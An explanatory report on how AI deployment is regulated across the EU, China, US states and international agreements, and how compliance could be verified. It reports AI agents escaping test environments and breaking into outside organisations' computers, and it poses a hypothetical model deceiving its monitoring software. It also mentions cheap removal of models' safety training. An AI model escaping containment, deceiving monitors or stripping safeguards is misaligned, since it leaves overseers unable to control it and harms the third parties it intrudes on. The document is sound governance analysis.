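# International Regulation of AI Deployment: Rules on Release and Use, and How Compliance Can Be Verified

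## Deployment, release and verification: the basic ideas

International regulation of AI deployment consists of the laws, agreements and company policies that govern who may use an AI system, for what, and from what date, when the system reaches people in more than one country. Deployment means making a system available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. The rules mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Physically, such a model consists of a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and the computers that run it. Anyone with the file and enough chips can use the model, and many disputes in this field are about who holds the file.

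### Rules on training and rules on deployment

A rule on training applies while a developer is still building a model. A treaty might, for instance, cap the computing power used in any one training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could verify such rules by locating AI chips and checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. According to the paper, an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous systems until an international body had approved a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), but the field's understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped for that. The paper therefore uses computing power as a proxy, since inspectors can at least count chips.

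A rule on deployment applies to the finished model and has to account for the setting in which it is used, which a chip count does not measure. The same weights can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on who can access them, what safeguards are in place, and what tools are attached.

Actual statutes mix rules based on training with rules based on deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main publication duty, a transparency report, is due when a model is deployed, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model for its own staff has therefore not deployed it.

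There are good reasons for "deployment" to cover use inside a company as well as public release. A model used internally does real work, often with fewer restraints than the version on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models read private code or launch new training runs. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced future systems will also be used first inside companies. Public products generate customer complaints, press reviews and independent research that regulators can see, but regulators learn about internal use only if the company chooses to report it.

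The California legislature evidently saw the problem, because the same statute requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It is hard to know when such a duty begins, because a developer can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, without any launch date. Starting the duty too early would burden ordinary research.

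### The range of release options

Developers have a range of options between using a model only internally and publishing it. The standard classification comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which draws on systems announced between 2018 and 2022 to describe six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface (so that customers can build the model into their own software), downloadable, and fully open. More open access lets outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly, but makes the risks harder for the developer to control.

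*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why hosting makes such a difference. A model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer can hand over the file, or it can keep the file and let people use the model, an arrangement Shevlane called structured access. This requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot remove the use controls or build a copy without them.

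Withholding part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online, which gave them the whole system.

The table shows what a developer keeps at each point on the range. It omits staged release because that means moving along the range over time.

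| Release option | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything that it chooses to log | Model, safeguards and permissions, at any time | The whole system |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Requests and answers, tied to a known customer | Model, safeguards and terms of use | One customer's access, one capability or the whole service |
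| Hosted access for the public | Requests and answers, tied to an account whose owner may be unknown | Model, safeguards and terms of use | The same, though a banned user may borrow another account |
| Download for approved users | Who received the file, but not what they do with it | Future versions only | Very little; at best a time-limited licence key expires |
| Open-weight release | Only what people post in public, such as modified copies | Future versions, which users may ignore | Nothing |

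A fully open release adds the training data and code, so that others can also rebuild the model.

The hosted options in the table are less secure than they look. Customers share passwords and screens, as Solaiman noted, and they can train a new model on the hosted model's answers. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. The security of hosting also depends on the file of weights staying secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before the planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

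A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control over them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can keep a model closed and release it later, but nobody can reverse a release. Others can also remove an open model's safeguards cheaply. *MAIAM* cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Today's largest models are much bigger and take serious hardware and skill to retrain, but Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can do the work once and publish the result for everyone else. The same openness also lets hospitals or ministries run a model on their own premises without sending data abroad, and lets researchers check a developer's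 claims for themselves.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that releasing a model is not enough to let people use it, because they also need the hardware and skill to run it. These requirements slow the spread of a very large model but give its developer no control over it.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with commercial interests. Shevlane raised this objection in 2022 and gave two answers. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, just as governments tell shops not to sell alcohol to minors. The second is that publishing a model is democratic only in a limited sense, because each user can do as they like with it but has no say over what anyone else does. The second answer seems right, but the outside rule-setting proposed in the first has largely not happened.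 RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes access terms that laboratories still set case by case, with no shared industry standard.

### Three kinds of rule

An access control limits who may use a system. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber opens a model's cybersecurity abilities to security researchers and firms. A usage restriction limits what a system may be used for, whoever the user is. OpenAI, for instance, barred the use of its early language model GPT-3 for spam. Staged release limits when users get access, by widening it in steps with a check between them.

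OpenAI set the precedent for staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a recent example. Z.AI presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners tested it first, and wider hosted access followed. Z.AI released the weights on 28 August, after two additional weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

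The rules a developer can apply depend on how it releases the model. Access controls and staged release both require the developer to control who can access the model, and it loses that control when it publishes the weights. It can then only restrict usage through the terms of a licence. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3, for example, requires a security review before any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion offers the model to others as a service. Z.AI could go to court over a breach, but it has no technical means of detecting one.

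### Why one country's rule is not enough

Suppose a hospital in Brazil uses a Californian company's model that runs on servers in Ireland. Brazilian regulators can make demands of the hospital, but the weights, the request logs and the engineers who could explain them are all abroad. If the regulators block the service, the hospital may turn to a provider in a fourth country or download an open-weight model.

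When a government has jurisdiction over an AI company, its decisions can also affect people in other countries who had no part in them. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the company cut off all its customers. Borders matter even less once a model's weights are published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

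A government may refuse to restrain its AI companies unless it can tell whether rival states are restraining theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a state that makes its own developers take costly precautions while other states do not. That state weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards from everyone else's systems. Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping a rule. Punishing violations is a separate task, and in nuclear arms control a different institution often handles it.

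### Four questions inside "is this system compliant?"

Baker and colleagues started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency and divided the verification of large-scale AI into subgoals: declared uses of chips are real, declared uses meet the rules, known data centres do no undeclared work, and no data centres are hidden. For a single deployed system, the same approach yields four questions:

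1. Is the declared model the one that is running?
2. Does that model meet the standard?
3. Do people use it only as the rules allow?
4. Are there undeclared copies?

Suppose a provider tells a foreign regulator that it serves version 3 of a model, that version 3 passed a test of whether it would help someone develop biological weapons, and that only vetted laboratories can use it. Any one of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

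The provider might have swapped in a cheaper version, or one with weaker safeguards. To check, an inspector could re-run a sample of recorded requests on the declared model and compare the answers, or rely on chips that sign a statement of what software they are running. Neither method shows whether version 3 is safe. That requires testing the model itself, and even then, as Baker and colleagues stress, verifying that a score is below some limit does not establish that the limit addresses the danger.

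Rules on use concern who uses a model and what they ask it to do. Even if the deployed model is genuine and well tested, a vetted laboratory could resell its account, or the provider's own staff could use the model for something they never declared. Inspectors would need logs to check for this, but logs hold trade secrets and private data, so much of the engineering in this area aims to let inspectors check the logs without reading them. Inspectors could also compare the total computation a data centre's chips performed with the amount the provider declared.

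A second copy of the model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, could be running in a building the inspectors don't know about, and no test of the public service would reveal it. The evidence has to come from chip records, whistleblowers or intelligence agencies, and detection depends heavily on scale. Baker and colleagues consider only operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, which a handful of such chips can provide.

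Strong evidence on one question cannot make up for weak evidence on another, because a provider that wants to cheat will do so on whichever question the inspectors check least well.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A check can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a breach when the party has kept the rule. Making a check stricter usually reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. For example, identical models can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so an inspector who compares answers has to decide how much difference to tolerate. With a wider tolerance, the inspector misses more small changes to the model but wrongly accuses fewer honest providers.

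Small violations are the hardest to catch because inspectors often work from random samples and estimates, which Baker and colleagues warn may not distinguish a small breach from statistical noise. If a provider swaps the model for one request in a thousand, an inspector who samples a hundred requests will probably see no swaps.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If a check wrongly flags one honest weekly report in a hundred, ten honest providers, who together file 520 reports a year, will face about five baseless accusations. Between rival states, each of those could undermine the whole agreement. Baker and colleagues therefore include the rate of false alarms among their criteria for judging a method. They suggest that inspectors respond to an ambiguous result in steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause or a partial penalty. A party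 that refuses to cooperate can be treated as in breach for that reason alone.

### The kinds of evidence

Legal texts show what a government or company has required, of whom, and with what penalty, but not whether anyone obeys. Theoretical work, mostly from game theory and arms control, predicts how parties would behave and how often inspectors would catch a cheat, given assumptions that may not hold. In controlled experiments, researchers commit the violation themselves, so they know the right answer and can count both missed violations and false alarms, though a real adversary may try something they did not think of. Studies of measured compliance compare what companies promised with what outsiders can see they did. Case reports describe actual releases, leaks and government orders, which involve pressures that a laboratory lacks, but there is usually no way to tell what would have happened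 under a different rule.

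## What national and regional laws require of deployed systems

The European Union, China and three American states have binding rules for AI systems that reach the public, but these rules apply at different stages. Chinese regulators examine a public chatbot before it launches. The EU mostly requires providers to prepare evidence that officials can demand later, while California requires them to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. A company operating in all three markets usually has to meet these requirements with the same model.

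### Whom the EU AI Act covers and what it bans

The AI Act has been law since August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text after legislators changed it in July 2026.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to non-EU providers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, a firm in Singapore that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Dutch employer has to comply even if its software never runs in the EU, because the employer uses the ranking there.

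The act does not cover military and national security uses, private use at home, systems built only for scientific research, or research and testing that a company does before its product reaches the market. The exemption for testing became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

The EU AI Act bans a short list of specific uses. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, scores citizens on their social behaviour with unjustified consequences, or infers the emotions of workers and pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may run live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, and normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to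 €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The July changes came in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. It was hard to decide when the maker of a general image generator is responsible for what its users produce. Under the final wording, a provider breaks the law if the product's purpose is to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them and the provider has no adequate safeguards. If users bypass the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on how it released the system. The law will presumably require less of a developer that has published its model's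 weights, because it can do less to correct the model.

### High-risk systems: who does the checking

A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the act. That list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and ensure adequate accuracy and security.

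Before sale, the provider must show that it has met all these requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. According to Osborne Clarke, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems for every use on the annex's list except biometrics. They check their own quality system and technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state, but a provider that has fully applied official European standards can choose to assess its own system. Regulated products follow the procedure set by their own product law.

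A provider can therefore sell a credit-scoring tool without outside assessment. It may even conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, but must then record this conclusion in an EU database before launch. The Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new statute. It would first have to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

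A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The more broadly providers describe their planned changes, the more this exception loosens the rule.

After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, following a written monitoring plan. It must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. It normally has 15 days to report, but only two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that would spoil later analysis of the cause. National regulators can demand the documentation and the training and test data. They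 can also get the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other methods have failed.

Almost none of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed it.

| Rule | Date before the Omnibus | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
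| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
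| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Providers could hardly show that they met unfinished standards. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can go on selling identical ones. The postponement therefore rewards companies that launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

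### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The rules for general-purpose models are separate from the high-risk list and apply regardless of how a model is used. Every provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

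The act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU market. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

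Providers in this class have four further duties, according to Osborne Clarke's text:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using it.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
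- They must protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The EU AI Act does not require companies to get permission before launching a general-purpose model, and it sets no score that a model has to reach. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to meet the act's duties. A company may rely on the code to show compliance or persuade the Commission that it meets the duties in another way.

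### What the Commission can do to a model, and what it has done

Only the Commission can enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this testing, it may ask for access through a programming interface or for source code. It can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

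A company that refuses access, misleads the Commission or ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

A recall would work for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the Commission could do little more than make the developer take down the download page.

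The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a provider builds on its own model, including the best-known chatbots. When supervising these systems, its staff can enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. They can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers keep much of their staff and hardware elsewhere.

The Commission used the first of its powers over models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs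 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and said the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Commission's tone became firmer over the autumn. On 11 September a spokesman told reporters that providers had to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in response to actual incidents. In October Virkkunen disclosed requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary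 disclosures insufficient. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the office was asking for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These are all requests for information. The Commission has announced no evaluation, recall or fine, and Euronews found legal experts divided over whether the act covers the incidents. Article 2 excludes testing before a model reaches the market, which favours the companies if the models were unreleased. But that exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and a test that reached a third party's computer arguably became one. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks that stem from "development". A court may have to settle the point, and until then the Commission's authority to request information is clearest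 for models already on sale.

### China: assessment and registration before launch

China has no general AI statute. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), applies several narrower regulations, mainly the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, including those offered from abroad. They exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

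In China, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. The provider submits its assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can test the model and return the application. The national office publishes a list of the services that pass. A company that builds an app on a listed model needs only a simpler local registration.

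TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that later became the basis of a national standard, describes what the assessment involves. The provider inspects at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The questions cover 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and leaks of personal data. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The 5% limit restricts unnecessary refusals, which neither the EU act nor the California statute does.

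Anyone can check a pass mark like this, which makes the Chinese standard clearer than "state of the art". But much of the test concerns political and social content, so a model could pass it and still be able to help an attacker break into a power grid.

Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible or audible label for people and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. The EU's marking rule resembles the hidden-label requirement, but China's rules make platforms do more of the checking.

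If the provider of a running service finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model, for instance by retraining it, and report the matter. During an inspection, the provider has to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service, and they can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

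On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement does not bind providers for now, but life-cycle standards could cover development and internal use, which the current measures do not.

### California, New York and Illinois

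California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind it. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or act too late if they wait, so the law is designed first to produce evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, they design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims.

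The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it considers a capability too dangerous, how it responds at that point, and how it secures its model weights. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

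The company must follow its own framework and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The transparency report gives a new model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain why.

After deployment, any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute also protects employees who work on these risks and warn the authorities about a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees may be the only people who know that the company's practice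 differs from its published framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor examines whether a company complies with its own published framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and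 Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). This can reveal broken commitments, but a company that committed to very little will still pass.

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine call the laws a de facto national standard because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state. The second view looks stronger on substance. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the laws very similar apart from the audit, and lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. The laws still set different deadlines for reporting an incident, which will matter to a company in the middle of an emergency.

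### One chatbot in Paris, Shanghai and Sacramento

Suppose a Toronto company launches a general-purpose chatbot in all three cities in March 2027, offering hosted access only. The company earns €10 billion a year and trained the underlying model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, above both the European and Californian thresholds.

| | Paris | Shanghai | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or at launch | Notifies the Commission during training; appoints a representative in the EU; prepares a technical file; publishes a training-data summary | Completes a security assessment; files the service and its algorithm with the CAC | Publishes a safety framework and a transparency report |
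| Permission needed | No | In practice, yes | No |
| What users see | Notice that they are dealing with AI | Labels on generated content; the service's filing number | Nothing extra under SB 53 |
| After launch | Reports serious incidents; keeps the file up to date | Removes illegal content, corrects the model and reports | Reports critical incidents; sends summaries of risk from internal use |
| Who may check | The AI Office | The CAC and its Shanghai office | The attorney general, mainly through the courts |

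Launching in Paris requires the most preparation, but the company submits little of it to officials beforehand. The company and its representative keep the technical file. The representative must hold a copy for ten years and must end its mandate if the company appears to be breaking its obligations. The chatbot needs no conformity assessment because general chatbots are not on the high-risk list. If the company began selling it in 2028 as a tool for screening job applicants, that product would need an assessment, which the company could do itself. French regulators cannot investigate the chatbot on their own, but they can ask the AI Office to act. The office has up to four months to say whether it will.

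The Shanghai launch would probably be delayed, because the company has to run the tests in Chinese, respond to the regulator's questions and wait to appear on the list. A foreign company would in practice also need a local entity or partner, and it might well use a separate version of the model with different refusals. The CAC would then have approved a different model from the one running in Paris, so approval in one city would be little evidence of safety in the other.

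In Sacramento the company can open on the day it publishes its documents. Nobody in the state government has to read them first.

Suppose that in May the company's engineers discover that the model has been deceiving their monitoring software in ordinary use, but has not yet harmed anyone. In California this counts as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company has 15 days to report it. The EU defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm of a listed kind, so the company may not have to report the deception there, though it would still have to reduce the risk. The Chinese measures cover illegal content and illegal use and would probably not require a report either, so the first regulator to learn of the deception would be California's, which has the weakest inspection powers of the three.

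The penalties differ even more. The Commission could fine this company up to €300 million for breaching its duties as a model provider. If the company refused an inspection of its chatbot business ordered by the AI Office, it could face periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day. California's maximum penalty for an entire violation is lower than that daily amount. In Shanghai, the main threat to the company is suspension.

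### Who has to prove what

In China the burden of proof is on the provider, which cannot launch until it satisfies the regulator. European law divides the burden between the provider and the Commission. The provider has to hold evidence that it complies, and a company above the computing threshold has to argue that it does not belong in the systemic-risk class. But the product is already on sale by then, and the Commission has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine. In California the state has to show that a company violated its own framework, failed to file a required report or made a materially false statement, and SB 53 gives officials no right to test the model or enter the company's premises. In Illinois, audits will give the state some evidence that it would otherwise have to gather itself.

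*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a US federal scheme that would require proof of safety before a model's release, modelled partly on drug approval and aircraft certification. A company would object that publishing a model is speech protected by the US Constitution, and courts have not settled that question. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, a federal court held that the author's code was speech, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not weights, and that a licensing scheme with proper procedures would survive a constitutional challenge. An agency would still need a new act of Congress to run one.

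Limits on what regulators can inspect also limit what they can learn about a deployed system. The EU has the broadest formal powers, but its articles on model evaluation mention "technical means and tools" without requiring any way to confirm that the model inspectors test is the one the public uses. Chinese inspectors face a similar problem when a provider updates a registered service. California's officials depend on what the company writes and what its staff are willing to report.

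### Cost, delay and self-assessment

EU legislators have conceded part of the complaint about cost. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, they describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected", although they attribute it more to missing standards and authorities than to the duties themselves. The usual reply is that the law spares small firms, since EU fines for them are capped at the lower of the two limits and the main US state duties begin at $500 million in revenue. This reply is convincing for frontier developers, because they already test their models and the extra work is largely documentation. It is weaker for a mid-sized company selling a hiring tool, which has to build a quality system from scratch. The revenue threshold also lets a small company with a dangerous model escape most of the state rules.

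Delay is a more serious objection to approval before launch than to the other designs. A model can be out of date within months, and Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, regard slow American rule-making as the largest obstacle to it. Neither the EU nor California requires official approval before a chatbot launches, so neither can cause that delay. But if a model turns out to be dangerous, people will have been using it while the regulator was still preparing its questions. Accepting that risk is easier to defend for a hosted model than for one with open weights.

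The objection to self-assessment is the hardest to answer. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others complain that the most demanding duties on frontier models rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Defenders reply that companies understand their models better than any inspector does, and that a published promise is useful because a court can punish a company for breaking it. Ziosi makes a version of this case but accepts that California needs stronger outside evaluation.

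The defence works well against a careless company, which will usually leave evidence that it broke its promises. It works much less well against a company that writes a vague framework or chooses flattering tests, since that company can do so without filing anything false. To catch this, a regulator needs standards that the company didn't write and people able to run the tests. China has such standards, though many of them serve censorship. The EU has the legal power to test but has not yet announced any use of it.

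## What governments have agreed with one another

Regulators in Brussels, Beijing and Sacramento have no right to enter a developer's offices abroad, so they depend on other governments for evidence held there. Since 2024, governments have produced one treaty on AI, a set of company pledges, two United Nations forums and several understandings between the American and Chinese presidents. None of these gives an outside body the right to inspect a deployed model.

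### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate it, but China did not. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. A signatory does not have to apply the treaty until it ratifies it, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified the treaty by mid-2025.

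The treaty binds states, and it affects companies only through what those states require of them. Each party must require its public authorities, and any contractors acting for them, to assess an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law before and during use. People must be able to find out that they are dealing with an AI system and to contest decisions that seriously affect them. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty leaves that decision to the party.

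For other private companies, a state may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing. This choice was allowed to secure American participation, and two parties could therefore treat the same commercial chatbot very differently while both comply. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party may also exempt activities that protect its national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Because of that condition, the treaty seems to cover tests in which an AI agent leaves its test environment and enters other people's computers, a case on which the EU's act is unclear.

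Each party to the treaty must have independent domestic oversight bodies and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss a poor report but cannot send inspectors or impose a penalty, so a government that neglects its duties mainly risks embarrassment. A state can also leave the treaty on about three months' notice.

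### The companies' pledges at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.AI). Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain in advance what it would do if a model approached one. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. This is a stronger promise about release than anything in the EU AI Act.

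However, each company chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the pledge, companies are to publish a safety framework and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", but they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. No government can enforce the pledge, and outsiders who later compared the companies' conduct with it found large differences between companies.

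California's SB 53 later made the published framework a legal requirement, so part of the non-binding promise made in Seoul became enforceable under state law.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments, companies and other groups then discuss it at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

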